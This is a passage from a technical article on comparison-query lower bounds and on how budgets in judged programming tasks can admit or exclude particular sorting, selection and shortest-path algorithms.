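But both lemmas give too weak a bound for finding the minimum. All rankings with the same smallest item form one cluster, which gives *n* clusters and a bound of log₂ *n*. Hu and colleagues explain that their lemmas count the certificates needed to cover all rankings, and *n* certificates are enough, one for each item that could be smallest. Because the right certificate isn't known in advance, a solver's decision tree has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves. For four items, that means at least eight leaves for four possible answers.

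### Solvers that flip coins

A solver that flips coins in effect picks a decision tree at random and follows it. If the solver never errs, each of its trees is correct and has a long path for some input. But different trees may have their long paths on different inputs, so the average number of queries can be lower than the deterministic bound on every input.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 cells contains a 1, and a solver must find it by reading cells. A solver that reads in a fixed order needs 999 reads at worst, since it can infer the last cell. A solver that reads in random order needs about 500 reads on average, wherever the 1 is.

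*Yao's principle* is the standard way to prove that no randomised solver does better. Let *T*(*r*, *x*) be the number of queries that tree *r* makes on input *x*. For any probability distribution over the inputs,

$$\max_x \mathbb{E}_r[T(r,x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_r[T(r,x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_r\mathbb{E}_x[T(r,x)] \;\ge\; \min_r \mathbb{E}_x[T(r,x)].$$

The left side is the randomised solver's expected number of queries on its worst input, and the right side is the best deterministic solver's average number on random inputs. One can therefore choose a convenient input distribution and consider only deterministic solvers. If the single 1 is equally likely to be in each cell, every fixed reading order takes at least about 500 reads on average, so any randomised solver that is always right also needs at least about 500 expected reads on its worst input.

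Randomness doesn't help much with sorting, because even when all orders are equally likely, the average path in the decision tree has length at least log₂(*n*!), or about 8,529 comparisons for a thousand items. It helps more with other tasks. The lecture notes *Matula's 2nd Largest Algorithm* cite an expected 1.5*n* comparisons for finding a median with randomness, while every deterministic algorithm needs at least about 1.75*n* in the worst case. The notes also describe a smaller saving for finding the second-largest item.

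A weaker form of the principle applies to solvers that sometimes err. Hu and colleagues compare a randomised solver that errs with probability ε on every input with deterministic solvers that err on a fraction 2ε of random inputs. The randomised solver's expected number of queries on its worst input is at least half the average number made by the best deterministic solver. They deduce that tasks with high average sensitivity still need many queries when errors are allowed. Deciding whether the number of inversions is odd takes on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons, even with an error rate of one in three.

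A budget, however, applies to each run rather than to the average over runs. With a budget of 500 reads, the random-order solver finds the 1 in half its runs on any input. A judge that ran it once would accept it half the time, but a judge that required ten independent runs to succeed would accept it only about once in a thousand attempts.

### Excluding a named algorithm

Every solver needs at least 8,530 comparisons to sort some list of a thousand items, so a budget below this lower bound would make the task impossible. The bound doesn't show whether bubble sort can stay within a budget of 10,000. To exclude bubble sort, an author has to find a list on which it exceeds the budget, and the judge has to use that list or a similar one.

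The choice of list matters a great deal. On a sorted list, bubble sort makes one pass of 999 comparisons and stops. If the list is sorted except that the smallest item is at the end, each pass moves that item only one place forward, so bubble sort makes 999,000 comparisons in a thousand passes. This list is still a poor test, because most of those comparisons are repeats. A bubble sort that remembers earlier replies needs only 1,997 queries on it and passes the test easily.

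A reversed list rules out both versions of bubble sort. Bubble sort only swaps neighbours, so each swap removes one inversion, and it has to compare every inverted pair directly. A reversed list of a thousand items has 499,500 inversions, and memory can't reduce the number of queries below that. A shuffled list of the same length has about 250,000 on average, so almost any shuffled list would also rule them out.

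No such list exists for an algorithm that never exceeds the lower bound, such as the double loop for finding duplicates with equality tests.

### Machine-checked lower bounds

*Formalizing Algorithmic Bounds in the Query Model in EasyCrypt* (Stoughton, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turns the adversary argument into a program. EasyCrypt is a proof assistant that cryptographers use to reason about games between an attacker and a defender. In this paper, the game is between a solver and an adaptive interactor, with a third program as referee. The referee keeps a list of all inputs that fit the replies so far and ends the game when they all have the same answer. To prove a lower bound, one writes an interactor and proves that the game lasts at least the required number of queries against every permitted solver.

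The theorem assumes little about the solver. The solver may flip coins, but its procedures must terminate, and it may not read or change the interactor's private variables. An invalid or repeated query counts as an error and ends the game. This rule loses no generality because a solver can store earlier replies. The solver never announces an answer in this game, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the solver is correct.

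Stoughton and colleagues applied the framework to three tasks. Finding out whether any bit in a row of *n* bits is true takes *n* reads. Finding the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list of *n* elements takes log₂ *n* reads, rounded up, which binary search achieves. Their first interactor for the search task proved only a lower bound of log₂ *n* rounded down, and they noticed that this was too low for a list of three elements. They then wrote a program that computed optimal strategies for small cases, which led them to a better interactor.

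For sorting, a table of bits represents the hidden order by recording whether item *i* is at most item *j*, and the interactor always gives the reply that keeps more orders possible. The proof assistant also checks the reasoning behind the interactor's replies, so it would reject a proof with a gap like the one in Klappenecker's rule.

Eberl (2026), in *Comparison-based Sorting Algorithms*, formalised the leaf count in Isabelle, another proof assistant. He defines a sorter as a data structure that is either a finished list or a query about two items paired with a function from the reply to the rest of the computation. The order of the items is available only through queries. Eberl proves that a sorter with at most *k* queries can return at most 2 to the power of *k* different lists. It must be able to return all *n*! orderings of *n* items, so 2 to the power of *k* must be at least *n*!.

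Eberl's theorem assumes that the items are distinct and that the sorter is correct for every possible order. Sorters in his model are deterministic and always finish. They may repeat a query, which can create branches that no order reaches, so he takes the largest number of queries over actual orders instead of the height of the tree.

Stoughton and colleagues also proved an upper bound for merge sort, using a second game in which the solver does announce an answer. They connected the two games by proving that if an interactor forces a solver to make a certain number of queries, the solver loses the second game against that interactor under any smaller budget. For 20,000 items, the lower bound for sorting is 256,909 comparisons and the upper bound for merge sort is 267,233. These bounds don't determine whether some other algorithm could sort within a budget between those figures.

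## Does the smallest possible budget leave only one algorithm?

The smallest possible budget usually leaves more than one algorithm. It excludes every solver that uses more queries than necessary on its worst input. On a few tasks this leaves a single strategy, but on many others it leaves a large number, sometimes infinitely many. It can also exclude the reference algorithm, as it does with merge sort on five items.

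### What counts as one algorithm

Two solvers can be the same in several senses. They can be the same program, letter for letter, but no budget leaves only one algorithm in that sense, because adding a comment changes a program without changing its queries. They can have the same decision tree, meaning they make the same query whenever they have received the same replies. Or their decision trees can differ only in how the items are named, as with two solvers that scan a list from opposite ends.

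The interactor receives only queries, so it can't distinguish two programs with the same decision tree, however much their other steps differ. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes a similar standard for programs in general. It defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so two differently written programs that both return a true-or-false input unchanged can express the same algorithm.

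Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no single standard captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is a teacher who sorts exam papers by dividing them into stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks. This is merge sort if every stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if one stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough small increases turn merge sort into insertion sort. If each increase preserves the algorithm, merge sort and insertion sort must be the same algorithm, which few people would accept. The answer also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two programs that differ only in how much memory they need may count as different algorithms on a phone but as the same one on a large computer.

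A query budget puts a sharp boundary in such a series. In another example from Blass and colleagues, a program follows a path down a tree with 63 true-or-false nodes, looking up six nodes on the way. A second program looks up all 63 nodes before it chooses a path. Programs between these two look up the first *k* nodes in advance and then follow the path, and each is almost identical to the next. If every lookup counts as a query, a budget of six admits only the first program, since even one extra node looked up in advance may be off the path, which would bring the total to seven. But the budget separates programs by the number of queries they make, and programs based on different ideas can make the same number.

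*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) measures the distance between two programs instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Two programs are close if a chain of simple transformations turns one into the other, where each transformation must preserve the behaviour of every program. Each chain is rated by its most complicated transformation, and the distance is the lowest rating of any chain. A judge couldn't use this measure because no program can calculate it, or even roughly estimate it, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs. Decision trees are a cruder standard, but an interface can enforce conditions on them.

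### When the budget fixes every query

Suppose an object is in one of 16 positions, and the solver may ask only threshold questions of the form "is it beyond position *m*?" The solver needs at least four questions to guarantee finding the object, and binary search is the only strategy that always succeeds with four. After the first question, the remaining three can separate at most eight positions, so the first must leave eight on each side, and only *m* = 8 does that. The remaining positions are always consecutive, so the same reasoning fixes the second question at 4 or 12, depending on the reply, and then every later one.

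Four questions leave only one possible tree for 16 positions because 16 is a power of two. With 15 positions, the tree has one leaf to spare, and eight different trees fit within four questions. With 12 positions, 94 trees do. To find the *k*-th zero among 200,000 cells, a solver limited to 18 queries, the smallest possible budget, can make its first cut anywhere from cell 68,928 to cell 131,072, because the remaining 17 queries are enough to search up to 131,072 cells on either side.

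The answer also depends on which questions are allowed. If the solver may choose any set of positions and ask whether the object is in it, the first question can use any of the 12,870 sets of eight. About 21 trillion decision trees (16!) fit the budget of four questions, counting two questions as the same when they divide the remaining positions in the same way. Each tree assigns the 16 positions to the 16 leaves in some order, so renaming the positions turns any tree into any other. The trees therefore count as one algorithm only if the names of the positions don't matter.

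One of these strategies can fix all its questions in advance. The solver numbers the positions from 0 to 15 in binary and asks, for each of the four digits, whether that digit of the target's number is 1. A solver restricted to threshold questions would need 15 questions if it fixed them in advance, one for each gap between neighbouring positions. Binary search needs only four because it uses each reply to choose the next question. A solver that can ask about arbitrary sets needs four either way.

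### When many schedules fit

Finding the largest of *n* items takes *n* − 1 comparisons, because every item except the largest must lose at least once. A solver with exactly that budget cannot let any item lose twice, so it must compare only items that have not lost yet. Any schedule that follows this rule succeeds, since each comparison removes one unbeaten item until only the largest remains.

The rule allows a scan, a knockout tournament and anything in between. For four items, 54 decision trees follow it. Counting trees that differ only in the names of the items as one leaves four, and the scan and the tournament are still different trees. For eight items, a scan may use the largest item in all seven comparisons, while a tournament never uses any item more than three times. No budget can allow one and exclude the other, because both make exactly *n* − 1 comparisons on every list.

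Sorting leaves even more algorithms to choose from. Sorting three items takes three comparisons in the worst case, and 12 decision trees achieve this. Eight items take 16, and more than 10^326,365 decision trees meet this limit while also having the smallest possible average number of comparisons. Treating trees that differ only in the names of the items as the same divides this count by at most 40,320, which leaves more than 10^326,360.

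In problems with continuous queries, the number of optimal methods can be infinite. *Optimal Acceleration for Minimax and Fixed-Point Problems is Not Unique* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies solvers that look for a *fixed point*, a point *y* that a map *T* leaves where it is. The solver can learn about *T* only by evaluating it, so each evaluation is a query. *T* never moves two points further apart. Let *D* be the distance from the starting point $y_0$ to a fixed point. After *N* − 1 evaluations, an optimal solver is guaranteed to end at a point that *T* moves by at most 2*D*/*N*. Park and Ryu had proved that no deterministic solver can improve this bound, even by a constant factor.

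The older optimal method, a version of Halpern's iteration, averages each new value with the starting point:

$$y_{k+1} = \frac{k+1}{k+2}\,T(y_k) + \frac{1}{k+2}\,y_0 .$$

Researchers took this pull towards the start to be the right mechanism for the problem. Yoon and colleagues found a second method, which uses the change between successive values instead:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + \frac{N-k-1}{N-k}\,\bigl(T(y_k) - T(y_{k-1})\bigr),$$

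with $T(y_{-1})$ defined as $y_0$. It has exactly the same guarantee, although the solver must choose *N* before it starts.

With two evaluations (*N* = 3), the two methods differ on a map *T* that reverses the sign of a number and has its fixed point at 0. Both start at 1 and evaluate *T* there. Halpern's method then evaluates *T* at 0, while the newer one evaluates it at −1/3. Both end at 1/3, which *T* moves by 2/3, exactly the guaranteed distance. Applying *T* repeatedly on its own would alternate between 1 and −1 forever.

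These two methods belong to a continuous family with *N* − 2 adjustable parameters, and Yoon and colleagues prove that every member has the same optimal guarantee. Their result for *minimax problems*, where one variable is chosen to minimise a quantity and another to maximise it, is weaker. They present a new method that matches the best known one, but both are optimal only up to a constant factor, so a better method might exist, and the smallest possible budget would then exclude both.

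### Merge sort and five items

Sorting four items takes at least five comparisons in the worst case. In *CMPSCI 250 Discussion #8*, a class exercise on drawing the shallowest possible decision trees, Barrington (2006) notes that several solutions exist. One is merge sort, which sorts two pairs with one comparison each and merges them with at most three. *Binary insertion sort*, which adds the items one at a time and uses binary search to find each one's place, also needs at most five.

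With five items, a budget of seven comparisons rules out both merge sort and binary insertion sort. Seven might be enough to sort five items, because they have 120 possible orders and seven comparisons can distinguish 128. But merge sort may need eight: one to sort two of the items, three to sort the other three, and four to merge the two groups. Binary insertion sort may also need eight, because it uses one, two, two and three comparisons to place the second to fifth items.

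OpenDSA's *Optimal Sorting* describes a method that sorts five items with only seven comparisons. The solver compares two pairs and then compares the larger items of those pairs. This gives a chain of three items in order, plus a leftover item known to be smaller than the chain's largest item. The solver inserts the fifth item into the chain and then the leftover item, using two comparisons for each. On the list [7, 3, 9, 4, 5] the run looks like this.

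| Query | Items compared | Reply | Orders that still fit | Orders the remaining queries can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 3 is smaller | 60 | 64 |
| 2 | 9 and 4 | 4 is smaller | 30 | 32 |
| 3 | 7 and 9 | 7 is smaller | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 and 7 | 5 is smaller | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 and 3 | 3 is smaller | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | 4 is smaller | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 and 3 | 3 is smaller | 1 | 1 |

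The last two columns show that a solver has almost no choice of queries. The second query must compare two new items, because reusing one of the first two could leave 40 possible orders, and the remaining five queries can separate only 32. The third must compare the two larger items or the two smaller ones, because any other choice could leave at least 20 orders, and four queries can separate only 16. The fourth must compare the fifth item with the middle one of the three items whose order is now known. Apart from renaming the items and reversing the order, every solver that stays within seven queries starts with these four.

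After that, the budget no longer determines every choice. If the reply to the fourth query had been that the fifth item was larger, the solver could next compare the fifth item with the top of the chain, or compare the leftover item with the middle. Either choice lets it finish within the budget. So more than one decision tree fits the smallest budget, although they all start the same way.

Merge sort departs from the forced opening at its third query. After comparing 7 with 3 and 4 with 5, it compares 9 with 4 to sort the three-item half. Twenty orders are then still consistent with the replies, too many for the remaining four queries to distinguish. An author who set the budget at seven to elicit merge sort would therefore reject every correct implementation of it, even though most programmers would consider one extra comparison irrelevant.

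### The exact minimum for sorting

The seven-comparison method generalises to *merge insertion*, which Ford and Johnson published in 1959. The solver compares the items in pairs, sorts the larger items of the pairs by the same method, and then inserts the others by binary search. The order of insertion matters because a binary search can take three comparisons in a list of four items, the same as in a list of seven. Merge insertion therefore orders the insertions to avoid searching lists that are just long enough to need an extra comparison.

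In the worst case, merge sort and merge insertion take

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lceil \log_2 k \rceil \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lceil \log_2 (3k/4) \rceil$$

comparisons respectively. No term of the second sum is larger than the corresponding term of the first, and the fifth term is 2 instead of 3. Merge insertion therefore has a lower worst case for every list of five or more items, which means that a tight budget excludes merge sort on all of them. For a thousand items, merge insertion takes at most 8,641 comparisons and merge sort 8,977.

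It is harder to determine whether merge insertion is optimal. For two to eleven items, it uses the minimum number of comparisons, which is 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19, 22 and 26 respectively. These minimums equal the lower bound from counting the leaves of a decision tree. At twelve items, the minimum exceeds that bound for the first time.

| Items | Bound from counting leaves | Fewest comparisons | Merge sort's worst case |
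|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 30 | 33 |
| 13 | 33 | 34 | 37 |
| 14 | 37 | 38 | 41 |
| 15 | 41 | 42 | 45 |
| 16 | 45 | 46 | 49 |
| 17 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| 18 | 53 | 54 | 59 |
| 19 | 57 | 58 | 64 |
| 20 | 62 | 62 | 69 |
| 21 | 66 | 66 | 74 |
| 22 | 70 | 71 | 79 |
| 23 | 75 | 75 or 76 | 84 |

The values for 16, 17 and 18 items come from *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022). Their program searches for a comparison that leaves a situation the remaining queries can sort, whichever reply it gets. It treats two situations as the same if renaming the items or reversing the order turns one into the other, because both then need the same number of comparisons. It also searches backwards from the sorted list, which lets it discard many situations early. Ruling out 45 comparisons for 16 items took 11 hours on a machine with 24 processor cores, and disproved Donald Knuth's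 conjecture that 45 would be enough. Ruling out 49 for 17 items took 115 hours.

An author who relied on the leaf count for 12 items would set the budget at 29 and make the task impossible. Nobody has determined the exact minimum for any list of 23 or more items. Stober and Weiß expect improved searches to find it for 23 and 24 items, but think larger lists will need other methods.

Merge insertion uses the minimum number of comparisons for every length up to 22, but not for every length beyond that. For 47 items it needs 201 comparisons, while sorting groups of 5 and 42 separately and then merging them takes 200. The smallest possible budget for 47 items would therefore exclude merge insertion as well as merge sort, but nobody knows whether that budget is 198, 199 or 200.

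### The seventh smallest of sixteen

A solver that fits a tight budget may not resemble any named algorithm. Cremer found one that selects the 7th smallest of 16 items with at most 28 comparisons, where the best previous method needed 30. An earlier computer search by Dörrer and colleagues had shown that 27 are not enough, so 28 is the exact minimum. A classical general method by Hadian and Sobel guarantees an answer only within 33 comparisons, five more than a budget of 28 allows.

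The solver starts with 15 comparisons. Call the smaller item in each comparison its winner. The solver compares eight pairs of items, then compares the eight winners in pairs. This makes four groups of four items, each with a winner that has beaten two others. The second item it beat, which had won its own pair, is the group's runner-up. The solver then holds a knockout tournament among the four runners-up, which takes three more comparisons. Whatever the replies, the solver now knows the same set of relations, apart from the names of the items.

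At most 13 comparisons remain, and these have no such pattern. The first compares the runner-up of one group with an item from another group that lost its first comparison. One possible reply shows that a certain group winner is smaller than ten other items. The 7th smallest has only nine items above it, so the solver can discard that winner and look for the 6th smallest of the remaining 15 with 12 comparisons. The later choices depend on what the solver has learned, and Cremer found no short set of rules that describes them.

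The complete solver is a program of 329 small functions, each of which handles one kind of remaining problem. One of the smallest finds the middle of three items, given that *b* is smaller than *c*. It compares *a* with *b*. If *a* is smaller, *b* is the middle item; otherwise, *b* is the smallest, and the function discards it and takes the smaller of *a* and *c*. Different runs can lead to the same function, so the program forms a *decision graph*, a decision tree in which identical branches share their code.

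Cremer also archived a second 28-comparison solver, with 365 functions. It shares the 15-comparison opening but continues with a different program. Different decision trees can carry out the same opening. A solver can complete one group of four before using the other twelve items, or compare all eight pairs first, and reach the same set of relations. Renaming cannot turn one schedule into the other, because the third comparison reuses earlier items in the first schedule and involves two new ones in the second. The number of functions alone doesn't prove that the two archived solvers' trees differ after renaming, since one tree can have several programs.

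A budget of 28 thus allows more than one algorithm but excludes the ones an author would be likely to teach. It also makes a solver hard to find. A depth-first search, which follows one choice to the end before trying another, found no 28-comparison solver in 50 minutes. Cremer found one in five seconds with *proof-number search*, which switches to a more promising choice before it has fully refuted the current one. A person or model that meets this budget has probably found a working search program or copied its output, and may not have learned a reusable method for selection.

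For the 8th smallest of 16, even the minimum number of comparisons is uncertain. Cremer gives a solver that uses 29, and the best lower bound is 28. Counting leaves cannot rule out 28, because the 29-comparison tree has about 248 million leaves and a tree of depth 28 can hold 268 million. Searches for a 28-comparison solver ran for up to six hours without finding an answer. A budget of 28 might therefore be impossible to meet, and a budget of 29 might be one more than necessary.

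## Which algorithms fit under a looser budget?

An author who wants a program to use merge sort must set a budget above the smallest possible one, which excludes merge sort on every list of five or more items. Which other algorithms fit the looser budget depends on how many comparisons they make. The comparison counts for a thousand distinct items are below.

| Method | Comparisons | Calculation |
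|---|---|---|
| Any method (lower bound) | 8,530 | log₂(1000!), rounded up |
| Merge insertion, at worst | 8,641 | 10,000 − 1,359 |
| Merge sort, at worst | 8,977 | 10,000 − 1,024 + 1 |
| Binary insertion sort, at worst | 8,977 | 10,000 − 1,024 + 1 |
| Randomised quicksort, on average | 10,986 | 2 × 1,001 × 7.4855 − 4,000 |
| Heapsort, at worst | 17,926 | 2 × (9,990 − 1,024) − 6 |
| Plain insertion sort, at worst | 499,500 | 1,000 × 999 / 2 |
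| Bubble sort, at worst | 499,500 | 1,000 × 999 / 2 |

The lower bound comes from counting leaves. Stirling's formula puts log₂(*n*!) at about *n* log₂ *n* − 1.4427*n* + ½ log₂(2π*n*), which here is 9,965.8 − 1,442.7 + 6.3, or 8,529.4. For merge insertion, OEIS's *A001768*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives a closed form:

$$n(z-1) - \left\lfloor \frac{2^{z+2}-3z}{6} \right\rfloor, \qquad z = \lfloor \log_2(3n+3) \rfloor .$$

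For a thousand items *z* is 11.

Plain insertion sort adds items one at a time to a sorted list, comparing each new item with those already there until it finds the right place. The *k*-th item needs up to *k* − 1 comparisons, so sorting 1,000 items takes up to 499,500. Bubble sort has the same worst case if it makes each pass one comparison shorter than the last, which it can do because each pass moves the largest remaining item to its final place at the end. With full-length passes, its worst case is 999,000.

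Heapsort arranges the items in a tree in which no item is larger than its parent. It repeatedly removes the largest item from the top and repairs the tree by moving another item down. At each level it compares the two children with each other and the larger child with the moving item, so it needs about twice as many comparisons as merge sort. Suchenek (2015), in *A Complete Worst-Case Analysis of Heapsort with Experimental Verification of Its Results*, derived the exact worst case, which is 17,926 comparisons for a thousand items.

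Randomised quicksort picks an item at random, called the pivot, and compares every other item with it. It then sorts the smaller items and the larger items separately in the same way. It compares the items of rank *i* and rank *j* only if it picks one of them before any item ranked between them. There are *j* − *i* + 1 items in that range, each equally likely to come first, so the probability is 2/(*j* − *i* + 1). Adding this up over all pairs gives an expected

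$$2(n+1)H_n - 4n, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n .$$

Hetzenberger, Moser and Zuleger (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell*, produced a machine-checked proof of this formula for lists without duplicates.

### Merge sort and binary insertion sort tie

Binary insertion sort is a simpler program than merge sort. It consists of one loop around a binary search, with no recursion and no merging, so it is an obvious candidate for substitution. Yet for every *n* its worst case is exactly merge sort's:

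$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lceil \log_2 k \rceil \;=\; \sum_{y=0}^{L-1} (n - 2^y) \;=\; nL - 2^L + 1, \qquad L = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil .$$

In binary insertion sort, the *k*-th item can go in *k* places, so finding the right one takes at most ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ comparisons. Adding this bound over all *n* items gives the sum on the left. The middle sum counts the first comparisons of all the searches, then the second comparisons, and so on. A search can need comparison number *y* + 1 only if *k* > 2^*y*, which is true of *n* − 2^*y* items.

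For merge sort, merging two lists with *m* items in total takes at most *m* − 1 comparisons, since the last item needs none. After *y* rounds of halving there are 2^*y* sublists, holding *n* items in total. Merging the two halves of each sublist takes at most its length minus one comparisons, so together these merges take at most *n* − 2^*y*. The halving stops after *L* rounds, when no sublist has more than one item. The total of these bounds is again the middle sum.

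Both algorithms reach this maximum. Each new item can go anywhere among the earlier ones, so a single list can make every binary search as long as possible. Dealing the sorted items alternately to the two halves, then doing the same within each half, makes every merge as long as possible. With a thousand items, the first term of the middle sum is 999, which is the number of comparisons in merge sort's final merge and the number of searches in binary insertion sort that make at least one comparison.

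In *Elementary Yet Precise Worst-case Analysis of MergeSort* (2017), Suchenek uses the same count of levels for merge sort and writes that the tie had gone unnoticed. But Li-yao Xia had recorded it as a coincidence in a 2015 comment on OEIS's *A001855*.

No worst-case budget on comparisons can admit merge sort and exclude binary insertion sort. The two algorithms differ greatly in how much data they move, but a comparison interface does not count moves. On a shuffled list of a thousand items, binary insertion sort makes about 250,000 moves, based on OpenDSA's estimate of *i*/2 moves for the *i*-th insertion, while merge sort makes about 10,000.

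A budget of exactly 8,977 comparisons also rules out one kind of merge sort. The bottom-up version starts with single items and merges neighbouring lists in pairs, which leaves lists of uneven length when *n* is not a power of two. With a thousand items, it eventually merges lists of 8 and 32, then merges the result with lists of 64, 128, 256 and 512 in turn. The formula for OEIS sequence *A003071* gives a worst case of 8,985 comparisons, so this merge sort would exceed the budget by eight, while binary insertion sort would stay within it.

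Limiting the average number of comparisons doesn't help either. *QuickXsort* (Edelkamp, Weiß and Wild, 2018) gives the average on shuffled lists as about *n* log₂ *n* − 1.24*n* for merge sort and *n* log₂ *n* − 1.38*n* for binary insertion sort. For a thousand items, the exact averages are about 8,707 and 8,587, so a limit between them would exclude merge sort but allow binary insertion sort.

### A separate budget for each list

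A budget that varies with the hidden list can separate merge sort from binary insertion sort. *Best-case Analysis of MergeSort with an Application to the Sum of Digits Problem* (Suchenek, 2016) shows that the smallest number of comparisons merge sort can make on *n* items equals the total number of ones in the binary forms of all the numbers below *n*. For a thousand items that minimum is 4,932, which merge sort achieves on a list that is already sorted. Binary insertion sort needs at least 7,987 comparisons on any list of that length, because a search among *k* places takes at least ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ comparisons. A budget of 5,000 on the sorted list would therefore allow merge sort and exclude binary insertion sort.

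With a small change, the solver can get around that test. It compares neighbours from the start of the list until it finds a pair in the wrong order, then switches to binary insertion. This takes 999 comparisons on the sorted list and at most 8,977 on any other.

The author could go further and run merge sort on every hidden list, using its count as the budget for that list. A solver that passes on every list must then make exactly as many comparisons as merge sort on each one. This can be proved by giving each leaf of a decision tree a weight of 2 to the power of −*d*, where *d* is the number of comparisons made to reach it. The weights in any tree add up to at most 1, since each comparison divides the weight above it between two branches. Merge sort never makes a comparison whose result follows from earlier ones, so the weights of its *n*! leaves add up to exactly 1. A solver that never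 exceeds merge sort's count gives every order at least as much weight as merge sort does. If it used fewer comparisons on any order, the total would exceed 1.

This rule excludes binary insertion sort, with or without the change. It also excludes quicksort, heapsort, and merge insertion, which has a better worst case than merge sort. It permits little more than rearrangements of merge sort, such as sorting the right half before the left, so it prevents substitution by nearly specifying the algorithm.

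### Choosing the threshold

An author who would accept several efficient sorting algorithms can use a single budget. To find it, the author works out how many queries each wanted and unwanted algorithm makes on the inputs the judge will use, then sets the budget between the two groups. If an unwanted algorithm needs no more queries than a wanted one, as with binary insertion sort, no such budget exists and the author has to change what the interface offers or counts.

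Suppose the unwanted algorithms are bubble sort and plain insertion sort, and the judge uses shuffled lists of a thousand items. Both algorithms have to compare every inverted pair. A shuffled list has about 250,000 such pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,300, so a list with fewer than 200,000 is extremely unlikely. Among the wanted algorithms with a guaranteed limit, heapsort has the highest, at 17,926 comparisons. Any budget from 18,000 to 200,000 therefore separates the two groups.

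The choice within that range matters for algorithms that the author didn't list. Consider a program that cuts the list into 20 blocks of 50, sorts each block by plain insertion, and merges the blocks. In the worst case, it takes 28,881 comparisons, 24,500 in the blocks and 4,381 in the merges, so a budget of 50,000 admits it on every list. With a budget of 20,000, it still usually passes on shuffled lists, where it takes only about 17,500 comparisons. Some authors might accept this program, since it does merge, but those who want the lower budget to exclude it have to test it on something like a reversed list, where it needs about 26,700.

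A low budget can also reject wasteful but legitimate versions of the wanted algorithms. A merge sort that makes two queries per comparison, to check for equality, may need 17,954 queries, which fits within a budget of 20,000 but not 10,000.

### Unlucky runs

Randomised quicksort has no useful guaranteed limit on comparisons. If every pivot happens to be the smallest item left, it makes 499,500, the same as bubble sort at its worst. With a budget equal to its average, 10,986, a correct quicksort would fail in nearly half its runs. The standard deviation is about 640 comparisons, so a budget of 20,000 is about 14 standard deviations above the average. Cantelli's inequality, a general bound for random quantities, limits the risk of exceeding that budget to one run in 199, and the true risk is far smaller.

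The judge can also set one budget for a whole batch of lists instead of one for each list. Over a hundred shuffled lists, quicksort's average per list varies by only about 64 comparisons, so a total budget of 1.2 million is safe for quicksort and excludes heapsort. But a shared budget can hide a failure on a single input. Suppose a quicksort always uses the first item as its pivot, and the batch consists of 99 shuffled lists and one sorted list. The sorted list takes 499,500 comparisons, and the whole batch takes about 1.59 million. This program would pass a shared budget of 2 million even though it would fail a budget of 20,000 per list.

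Random pivots protect quicksort only if the judge fixes the list before the run. Quicksort compares its pivot with all the other items, so an adaptive interactor can identify the pivot by the second query and reply that it is smaller than everything else. The interactor can therefore force at least 250,000 comparisons, whichever pivots the program picks. An author who combines an adaptive interactor with a budget of 20,000 excludes randomised quicksort, perhaps without meaning to.

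A solver can guard against this by controlling its pivots. Edelkamp and colleagues study a family of quicksorts that use another algorithm, such as merge sort, on one side of each split. They add a fallback that chooses pivots by median of medians, a slower method that guarantees neither side is too large. The worst case then falls to *n* log₂ *n* plus a constant multiple of *n*, while the average hardly changes. They do not specify the constant, so an author who wanted to allow this version would still have to work out its count for a thousand items.

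### Algorithms the author has not thought of

In the shortest-path problem, a budget can admit an algorithm invented after the author set it. A network has *n* points and *m* one-way links, each with a nonnegative length, and the solver must find the distance from a starting point to every other point. In the *comparison-addition model*, the solver sees which points each link joins but not the lengths. It can only add two lengths or compare two, and each operation takes one step. This is a query-counting interface, and any bound on running time in this model also limits the number of queries.

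Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a provisional distance for each point it has reached. It repeatedly takes the point with the smallest provisional distance, marks that distance as final, and checks whether the links from that point give shorter routes to others. With a good *heap*, a data structure for finding the smallest item, it takes on the order of *m* + *n* log *n* steps. According to *Directed Shortest Paths via Approximate Cost Balancing* (2020), this was then the best running time known in the model. Because the algorithm finalises distances from smallest to largest, it also sorts the points, and researchers generally believed that any solution would take at least as long as sorting.

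*Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) disproved this with an algorithm that takes on the order of *m* log^(2/3) *n* steps. On *sparse* networks, where *m* is at most a constant multiple of *n*, this bound grows more slowly than Dijkstra's.

Dijkstra's algorithm is slow when many points are waiting, because it must repeatedly find the nearest one. Duan and colleagues reduce the number of waiting points that matter. They group all points whose distance is below some limit, then follow links outwards from the waiting points for *k* rounds, without sorting anything. This settles every point in the group whose shortest route from a waiting point has at most *k* links. Any other point in the group depends on a waiting point that leads to at least *k* of the group's points. In a group of *s* points, at most *s*/*k* waiting points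 can lead to that many, and only these *pivots* need further work.

The algorithm then divides the distances into narrower ranges and repeats the procedure within each. If each level of division makes about 2 to the power of *t* ranges, there are about (log *n*)/*t* levels. The rounds of following links cost about *k* steps per point on each level. Sorting the pivots into ranges costs about *t* steps per pivot, or *t*/*k* per point, and there is a further cost of *t* per point overall. The total per point is on the order of

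$$\frac{k\log n}{t} + \frac{\log n}{k} + t .$$

With *k* near log^(1/3) *n* and *t* near log^(2/3) *n*, all three terms have order log^(2/3) *n*.

In a star-shaped network, finding the distances can take fewer queries than ordering the points by distance. Suppose a thousand links lead from the starting point to a thousand separate points. Each distance is the length of one link, so the solver can return all the distances without any queries. Ordering the points means sorting a thousand arbitrary numbers, which takes at least 8,530 comparisons.

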